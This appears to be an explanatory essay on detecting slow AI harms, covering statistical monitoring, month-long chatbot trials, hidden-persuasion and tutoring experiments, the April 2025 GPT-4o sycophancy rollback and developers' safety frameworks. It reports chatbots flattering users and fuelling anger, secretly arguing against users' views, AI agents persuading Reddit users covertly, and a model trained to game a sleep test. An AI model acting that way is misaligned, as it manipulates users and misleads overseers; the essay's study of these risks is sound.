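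According to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, this analysis would have given a warning about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman. According to the same evidence, an alarm would have identified him as an outlier, not as a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommended using such charts to decide where to look first, and checking for data errors and differences between patients before suspecting anyone. They also noted that a plan to register patients with a practice instead of an individual doctor would make one doctor's excess deaths harder to see in a practice with several doctors.

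Monitoring has since worked in hospitals, where the records are better. Imperial College has produced monthly alerts about unusual death rates in English hospitals since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, a description of the project, credits the alerts with playing a critical part in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that was later the subject of a public inquiry.

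### Using these methods on AI

An employee of a chatbot company could do what Reynolds did. They might notice in the usage data that a new feature keeps people chatting past midnight, or find an internal sleep study that managers had decided not to publish. They would need protection from dismissal and a way to reach someone outside the company who can interpret the figures, because Reynolds promptly reported the right numbers to people who did not understand what they meant.

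Tips are less useful when nobody suspects anything, as with the insomnia. They are better at revealing evidence a company already has than at discovering a harm nobody has measured.

Comparing someone with their peers works only if the peers act independently. Shipman stood out because the doctors around him made their own decisions. If 1,000 clinics used copies of one AI model, and it missed one extra case of a disease at each clinic every year, every clinic's record would look like its neighbours' and none would trigger an alarm. Investigators would have to compare these clinics with others that used a different model or none, or with the same clinics' records from before they adopted the model. Separate models may also cause similar harms if companies train them on similar data or all reward them for long conversations.

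When copies share a fault, investigators can at least add up the evidence from all of them. No single clinic would notice one extra missed case, but 1,000 across all the clinics might be detectable. As with the bank's write-offs, this depends on how investigators group the records. The fault might show up if they grouped the records by model version instead of by clinic, but only if each clinic had recorded which version it was using.

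Most slow harms from AI have no fraudster behind them. If nobody is trying to hide the harm, nobody will forge records or keep numbers just below an alarm limit, so a simple test can remain useful after its details become public. This does not hold when a company conceals what it knows or an attacker studies the monitor. A developer could also defeat the test by accident, by adjusting a model until it no longer sets off the alarm but still causes the harm.

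But fraud investigators have clues that investigators of AI harms lack. They can ask who gained, and ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. A chatbot company earns money from long conversations whether or not they damage anyone's sleep, so its profits are little evidence of whether the harm is real. Good intentions are also little evidence that a product is harmless. The adviser who reviewed Shipman's records found the idea of a murderous colleague so incredible that he hardly considered it, and people who trust an AI company could dismiss an unusual statistic in the same way.

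Regulators could also run a deliberate version of the Andersen experiment to estimate how much harm goes undetected. They would choose some AI companies at random, audit them thoroughly, and compare the number of harms found there with the number that came to light at the others. Random selection would remove the worry that the audited companies were worse to begin with, though there may be too few large AI companies for a precise estimate. Regulators could draw a larger sample from the many businesses that use AI systems. The estimate would still cover only harms that an audit can find.

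## Experiments that expose people to chatbots for weeks

People who sleep badly may chat more at night, so researchers studying ordinary users can't easily tell whether the chatbot use or the sleeplessness came first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Researchers can then calculate how much difference luck is likely to make.

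Many chatbot trials consist of a single conversation, which is too short for effects to accumulate. A few have lasted between three weeks and a semester. They cover companionship, political opinion and learning, not insomnia, but they show what a trial of a slow harm can detect and how large an effect it can miss.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 70B warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They set the dose with a multiplier between −1 and +1. Steering is more complicated than giving the model written instructions,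 but in the researchers' tests it held up much better when users asked the model to behave differently.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and completed a follow-up survey about a month later.

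After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about half because the warm versions became less appealing and half because people grew to like the cold ones more. A one-day trial would have overstated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models on people's reactions to brief, isolated conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

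Attachment grew over the same month. Every Friday participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and their ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it could be a reaction to the trial ending. People who had used a warm version also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one, which is harder to explain as a reaction to the ending. Among people who had only a single session, there was no clear difference a month later.

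Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The straight-line estimate that worked for air pollution would fail here, because comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would miss the strongest effect between them. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the median 2025 release was about as warm as their own model at +0.28, so making such a model a little warmer would move it towards the peak.

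The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. On one test, which covered a wider range of multipliers than the trial, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery.

Four weeks of use produced no measurable benefit to wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so that comparison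 is weaker than the others.

An interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way is narrow for a psychology experiment, but a slow harm could easily be small enough to fall within it. Suppose doctors diagnose insomnia in the worst 5% of people on some sleep score, and the scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score worsened by 0.05 standard deviations, the share past the cut-off would rise from 5.0% to about 5.5%. That increase is five times the effect of the invented chatbot, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.01 standard deviations. A simple two-group trial would need about 160,000 people per group to detect a shift that small.

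Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. The pattern was more common with warm versions, which produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with cold versions. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one. These figures count people whose ratings of wanting and liking moved in opposite directions over a month, not people who became addicted. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is also borderline. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a test that allowed for a change in either direction would have come out right at the conventional 5% limit.

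### When people choose their own dose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent, so this result does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

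The participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study shows only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the study. For example, a break-up in the second week could lead someone both to talk to the chatbot more and to finish the month lonelier. To find out whether long use does harm, researchers would have to assign the minutes at random, perhaps five a day for some people and thirty for others.

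Even the randomised comparison between text and voice needs careful interpretation. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for this difference, Fang and colleagues found voice users slightly less lonely and less dependent. But if the voice keeps people talking and long conversations make them lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the voice's harm from the comparison. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge could be due to holidays or the season.

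When people choose how much to use a product, comparing heavier and lighter users can just as easily make it look good. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an AI maths tutor offered to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been keener to begin with.

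*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. The measure of impact also did not distinguish benefit from harm, because it recorded only how far each answer was from neutral.

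Before the trial, Guingrich and Graziano predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the word games. To test this, they checked four weeks after the trial ended how much people in each group were still using what they had been assigned. This is a good test because it measures what people do when nobody is paying them. But with about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, so finding no difference would be only modestly reassuring. If 10% of the word-game players kept playing, about 25% of the Replika users would have to keep chatting for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a questionnaire score, the difference would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations, or less if adjusting for starting scores made the comparison more precise.

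### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of slow, hidden influence. In the experiment, 3,160 people were given a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

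Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If its three groups were equal, this trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two groups. On a question that splits people evenly, that is a shift of about 6 percentage points. Each group would have had about 1,050 people, so the standard error of the difference would be √(2 / 1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations, and a true effect must be 2.80 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of detection.

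The trial could have detected smaller effects by adjusting for people's initial opinions. If opinions before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a political view over two months, the adjustment cuts the standard error by 40%. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is then about 0.07 standard deviations, or just under 4 points.

| | Without adjustment | Adjusted for earlier views |
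|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Range compatible with an estimate of 0.034 | −0.05 to 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| People per group needed to detect 0.034 reliably | 13,600 | 4,900 |

The effects in the first two rows are in standard deviations, and the whole table assumes groups of equal size. On either calculation, the observed effect of 0.034 is too small to distinguish from zero, but it is also compatible with a true effect more than twice as large.

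The result rules out a large average effect from this kind of persuasion over eight weeks. That should greatly ease the fear that a chatbot could, in a couple of months, quietly bring about the same change as an open argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

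A small effect could still matter if it builds up over time. If the 0.034 is real and keeps accumulating at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations in a year. If people stop responding after the first few arguments, it would stay at 0.034 or fade. An average taken after eight weeks is consistent with either outcome. A small effect could also matter if it moved everyone in the same direction. In the trial, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. Someone trying to win a vote would push everybody the same way, and a shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million people is a million changed answers.

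### Why open persuasion works so much better

Other trials had already shown that open persuasion by AI can be strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, where the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, the AI moved people about 13 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

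These results don't contradict the eight-week trial, because the two measure different things. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In a short experiment everyone receives the message because the researchers arrange the conversation. The hidden persuader had to wait for a user to bring up economic policy, which many people probably seldom do. A small average effect could therefore mean that the arguments were weak or that people hardly ever encountered them.

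The hidden chatbot also had to avoid sounding like a campaigner. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over human debaters to the amount of information it could deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Users would soon notice the persuasion if a chatbot inserted several hundred words of one-sided facts into a chat about a gas bill. Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were persuasive when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they only gave information.

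Timing explains less of the gap. Opinions drift back after a persuasive conversation, so measuring soon afterwards overstates the lasting effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week trial faded equally fast, a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, four times the hidden effect.

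Open persuasion would be the larger danger if campaigns could get people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion having an effect outside studies. This lack of evidence counts against large effects, but small ones could go unnoticed. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, which could hide a shift of 1 point.

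### A semester with an AI tutor

In studies of learning, researchers can measure what people can do without asking how they feel. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland over one semester. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their course pages. Where sections of the same course could be compared, students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. Their participation on the course website, which included quizzes, assignments and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

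These effects are large, and at first sight they fit the familiar worry that students let the AI do the work and learn less. The way students used the tutor partly supports this. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the study, reports that about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

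But only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those opened it just once, as the education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). If all the harm fell on the users, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. A loss that large would move a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. The share of users may have been higher in the sections behind the 0.37 figure, but even at 40%, the loss per user would be more than 0.9 standard deviations.

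The tutor could have affected students who never opened it. Students might have taken an official AI tool as a sign that the university approved of AI, and then turned to other chatbots, whose use the tutor's logs would not record. Liu and colleagues say that readers should take the wider AI environment into account. Chance is at least as good an explanation for the lower grades. The researchers randomised instructors, so the trial compared two groups of 15 teachers, even though it included more than 2,000 students. A few strict graders in one group could produce a sizeable gap. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. That result implies that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations or larger.

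*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial that covered 7,200 students over three semesters and encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools. Learning improved, with no change in measured engagement. The tools differed from the Maryland tutor, which only two instructors had set, by the end of term, to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. Neither trial refutes the other, but the Maryland result is too fragile to establish that access to an AI tutor generally harms learning.

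### From weeks to years

Extending the trends from these trials can give badly wrong predictions about what five years of chatbot use does to people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, which would add up to about 100 points in a year on a 100-point scale. The advantage of the warm chatbot, which shrank from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions, would disappear in about eleven more and then turn negative. Both trends have to bend at some point, but the trial ended too early to show where. Some harms may also start late. For example, a doctor who relies on AI might keep her skills for a year before they fade.

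Longer trials lose more people. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, 91% of those who started stayed to the end. If a trial kept losing people at that rate, about 30% would remain after a year. The loss might slow once the least committed people had left, but those who remained would be unusual.

Dropouts can also hide the harm. Suppose 50 people in one group and 60 in the other develop insomnia, but ten of the 60 are so tired that they stop answering surveys. The researchers would count 50 in each group and report no difference. Kirk and colleagues found similar dropout rates in all their groups, which is reassuring, but people in different groups can still leave for different reasons.

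The people in these trials also had very little contact with a chatbot.

| What chance decided | Length | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | About 2 to 3 hours in total |
| Text or voice | 4 weeks | About 2.5 hours in total, on average |
| Replika or word games | 3 weeks | At least 3.5 hours in total |
| Hidden or open persuasion | 8 weeks | Hidden arguments only when the topic came up |
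| AI tutor in the course | One semester | None for about 85% of students with access |

A heavy user of companion apps, who may spend more than three hours a day on them, could get as much exposure in one evening as a trial participant gets in a month. Researchers can't simply increase the exposure, because an ethics committee is unlikely to let them assign people to three hours of late-night chat for a year if they suspect that it causes insomnia, and approval gets harder as the suspicion grows. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, and resources on human-AI relationships when the trial finished. These sensible precautions may also make the trial safer than ordinary use of the product.

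Hidden influence is also difficult to test because people can't fully consent to an experiment whose purpose the researchers conceal. In one experiment on Reddit, AI agents tried to change people's minds without revealing that they were AI. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the agents' tactics.

General samples also include few of the people most at risk. If 1% of users were especially susceptible, as in one version of the insomnia example, a trial of 2,000 people would include about 20, split between its groups. Even a severe effect on them would barely change the average. Kirk and colleagues caution that their findings describe the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest more direct harm to vulnerable users.

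Trials that randomise individuals also assume that one person's chatbot doesn't affect anyone else in the study. That is reasonable for strangers over a few weeks, but less so over years. A belief that one user picks up from a chatbot can spread to friends who never use it, or those friends can talk the user out of it. If half of an office relies on AI for its writing, the other half may have to do the same to keep up. A trial comparing the two halves would miss any effect they shared, and gradual disempowerment would consist almost entirely of such shared effects.

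Researchers could instead randomise whole schools, firms or towns, which would capture effects that spread within each one. But this would make the estimates less precise. In the Maryland trial, 2,379 students gave little more precision than 30 instructors could provide.

For studying harms to individuals, taking a chatbot away from people is more practical than giving them one. Researchers could go further than switching off notifications. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours every night and pay a randomly chosen half to stop at midnight for three months. No one would have to use the chatbot more than they already chose to, and the participants would be the heavy users whom the existing trials lack. If the group that stopped slept better, late-night chatbot use would be a likely cause of their poor sleep, though an earlier bedtime without any screen might also improve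 sleep.

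## What tests before release measure and miss

Before release, a developer has a finished model and perhaps a few testers, but researchers can't yet run a trial on people who use the chatbot late at night. The developer therefore judges the model mostly by its outputs. This works well when a single output can do the harm, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It works less well when a chatbot gradually causes people to lose sleep.

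### What a test score covers

Standard evaluations have a program, a person or another model grade one answer, one completed task (such as a bug fix) or one conversation at a time. The final score is usually an average or a count of failures.

Testers can use a count of failures to estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails. If they draw n prompts at random from real use and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 prompts with no failures, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If 100 million users each sent ten messages a day, a model failing at that rate would still give a million bad replies a day, though more testing would lower the limit.

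No amount of this testing would establish an upper limit on how much insomnia the chatbot causes. Every reply that keeps a user awake is acceptable by itself, so the chatbot could have a failure rate of zero and still cause 100,000 cases a year. The harm depends on how many replies a person reads, at what hour and on how many nights, and testers don't record these things when they mark each reply separately.

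Li and colleagues point out that a test with several turns gives no evidence about sustained use if graders label only the final answer. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that months of conversation with a companion chatbot can end in harm without any single turn crossing a safety threshold.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation.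 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable.

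A preference can be too small for any tester to notice but still clear in user ratings. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 52% of agreeable answers and 50% of franker ones. About 9,800 ratings of each kind of answer would be enough to detect that difference reliably, by the sample-size formula for two proportions. A product with 500 million weekly users could collect them quickly. Training on those ratings could then reward agreement in every conversation, even though each rating was only one person's reaction to one answer.

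The update went through four kinds of check before its full release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Spot checks by experienced staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
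| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The staff who tried the model were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and users who liked the model, and chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

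The A/B test could hardly have exposed the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that the company had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval. Short comparisons also favour a friendly model, as the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues showed. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

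But OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a problem. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that sycophancy is hard to test for, and better evidence that a company can launch a model without measuring a risk it has already documented.

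The change was also large and sudden enough for the company to notice within three days. A slower drift would have been harder to see. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose each had made the model agree with users 2 percentage points more often, taking the rate from 50% to 60%. Testers who compared each version only with the previous one would miss the 10-point total. To see it, they would have to keep the first version for comparison. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that such a drift happened, but its launch process had no measure that would have revealed one.

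After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a fault was testers' impressions. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and the company would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It had already said in its first post that it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

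Most of these changes address the failure directly. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, though users may be very satisfied with a habit that harms them, such as chatting until three every morning. The two posts contain no test scores and no threshold for how sycophantic a model must be for OpenAI to block its release, so outsiders cannot check how strict the new rule is.

### Simulating weeks of use

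Testers can come closer to detecting a slow harm by having a second AI model play the user. They give the simulated user a personality and a problem, let it talk to the assistant over a series of sessions, and keep the assistant's memory on throughout. A month of use might take an afternoon to simulate. Li and colleagues recommend varying the order in which the user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and the changes of topic. They also want testers to use the product as sold, because memory and system instructions can change how the same model behaves over time.

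Li and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Testers could simulate 200 such users, each with 30 sessions that end with the same final question, and put that question to 200 fresh copies of the assistant with no history. If the assistant agreed in 60% of the conversations with a history and 20% of those without one, the history would be responsible for the difference.

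With 20 replies per session, the test would produce 120,000 replies from assistants with a history, but replies within one history depend on each other, so the sample for the final comparison is 200 histories. With agreement rates near 50%, the testers could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more simulated users.

A test like this measures what the assistant does, but it cannot establish what happens to people because, as Li and colleagues caution, simulated distress or dependence does not prove that real users would experience either. A language model playing a tired user can write that it is tired, but this does not show that a real user would lose sleep. The model also returns every evening because the testers programmed it to, whereas a real user might get bored, go on holiday or ask a friend instead. The simulation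 leaves out much of what would normally correct the harm.

Researchers could check simulated users against completed trials. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's preference for the warm chatbot weakened over twenty conversations, while their attachment to it grew. Simulated users given the same conversations should change in the same way. If they stayed as enthusiastic as they were on the first day, developers would have little reason to trust them to predict how real users would respond on day 30. Even a good match would support the simulation only for similar people over a similar period, and no trial has yet produced five years of results.

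The alternative is to test on a small number of real people before a wider release. A study Google DeepMind (2026) published in March had three conditions, which the company calls a non-AI baseline, non-explicit steering and explicit steering. Researchers measured participants' attitudes afterwards and looked at their behaviour. The company bases its tests for harmful manipulation in its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Testing on real people avoids the problem of simulated feelings, but a developer that releases a new version every few months can't put each one through a long trial.

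### Which harms can stop a release

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or halt work on a model. A developer may note an ordinary test score and launch anyway, but a threshold in a framework commits it to act. The definitions of harm behind those thresholds therefore affect which tests matter most.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This version is dated nine days before the company began releasing the sycophantic update. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical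 weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

A diffuse harm can be large enough to qualify. If a chatbot cost each of 100 million users $2,000, the total would be $200 billion. The insomnia fails other criteria, because people could already lose sleep because of screens in 2021 and the company could remedy much of the harm by changing the product. A slow harm could still qualify if it were irreversible, as gradual disempowerment might be. Someone would then have to devise a test of AI models that closely tracked the danger, and nobody has yet settled even which statistics would show it.

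Requiring risks to be measurable is reasonable for a document that ties decisions to test results, but it keeps harms without a good test off the list, so they get less testing. OpenAI has a second list for risks that need more research. That list covers dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, but not persuasion or emotional dependence.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in version 2, on the grounds that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions at the level of society. The company said it would continue to study persuasion and emotional wellbeing, and to investigate influence operations, outside the framework. The small effect in the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion somewhat supports dropping the category, at least for political opinion. But even if persuasion had still been tracked, the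 framework would probably not have applied to the sycophantic update, because it covers an incremental update only when the model's capabilities grow unexpectedly.

Capability tests also don't measure what matters for slow harm. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could do. Measuring effects on sleep or loneliness requires testing the ordinary product as ordinary people use it at night. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon could still make its users sleep worse or feel lonelier.

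In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If tired chatbot users had 500 extra fatal car crashes in a year across a continent, the deaths would not meet that test, because no single incident connects them. They might still fall under OpenAI's wider wording, which covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

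This second framework covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier. OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with election interference and influence operations as examples. That definition fits a deliberate campaign better than a chatbot that learned to flatter by accident. OpenAI has set severity levels for the other three categories but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

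Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a threshold for accumulated influence. In September 2025 it added a level for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially "over the course of interactions with the model" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The resulting harm must be severe in expectation, so small effects on many people could count. The level covers only misuse in certain high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April and still includes manipulation among its misuse risks, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

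| Framework | Harm that counts | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Left out, as persuasion |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Covered, but with no levels |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe harm | One level, for misuse, which the company calls exploratory |

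Anthropic relies more on written assessments. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for published risk reports and external review. A report can discuss a gradual harm that has no numerical threshold, but when Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0, it described the policy as a way to mitigate catastrophic risks.

Losing control of a model also differs from losing influence over society. In OpenAI's second framework, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, every company might be able to switch off its own AI but decline to because its competitors would keep theirs running. Models could then pass tests of whether they resist shutdown while people still lost influence over society.

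In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The revision is meant to combine safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those plans respond to sudden dangers and include nothing specific about dependence or flattery.

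### Testing for tendencies

Developers can learn something useful about a slow harm before release, without measuring the harm itself, by measuring a tendency that might cause it. Examples include flattery, discouraging users from seeking other advice, and prolonging a conversation after someone has said good night. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often a model sides with the user in an evenly balanced dispute, testers need about 1,600 different disputes for each version. Running this test is far easier than following 1.5 million people for a year, and testers can repeat it for every update.

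For the insomnia, testers could write conversations in which a user mentions at two in the morning that they have work the next day, and count how often the old and new versions ask another question or offer to continue. If the new version did so in 30% of cases and the old one in 20%, the developer could fix it before launch without proving that anyone had lost sleep. The fix would probably take little work, so weak evidence of harm would be enough by Hill's standard.

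It is hard to convert a test score into an amount of harm. Ten more invitations to continue per hundred conversations might keep thousands of people awake, or none. Studies of real users are needed to connect the two, and there is some evidence of a connection for sycophancy. Li and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which found that three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions.

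Harm may not rise steadily with the behavior a test measures. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a developer who looked for the most sycophantic version would probably have misidentified the riskiest one. A company might also train its model on the test. A chatbot could then learn to say "you should get some sleep" and follow it with an interesting fact that keeps the user talking. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping some test conversations secret and regularly writing new ones.

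Critics of longer testing object that it costs money and delays products that help people. Li and colleagues accept this and propose that the amount of evidence required depend on the product. A tool that does one isolated task would need much less evidence than a chatbot sold as a companion or personal adviser. They also want companies to report which patterns of use they tested, on whom and for how long, so that nobody takes a good score on single answers as proof that years of use are safe.

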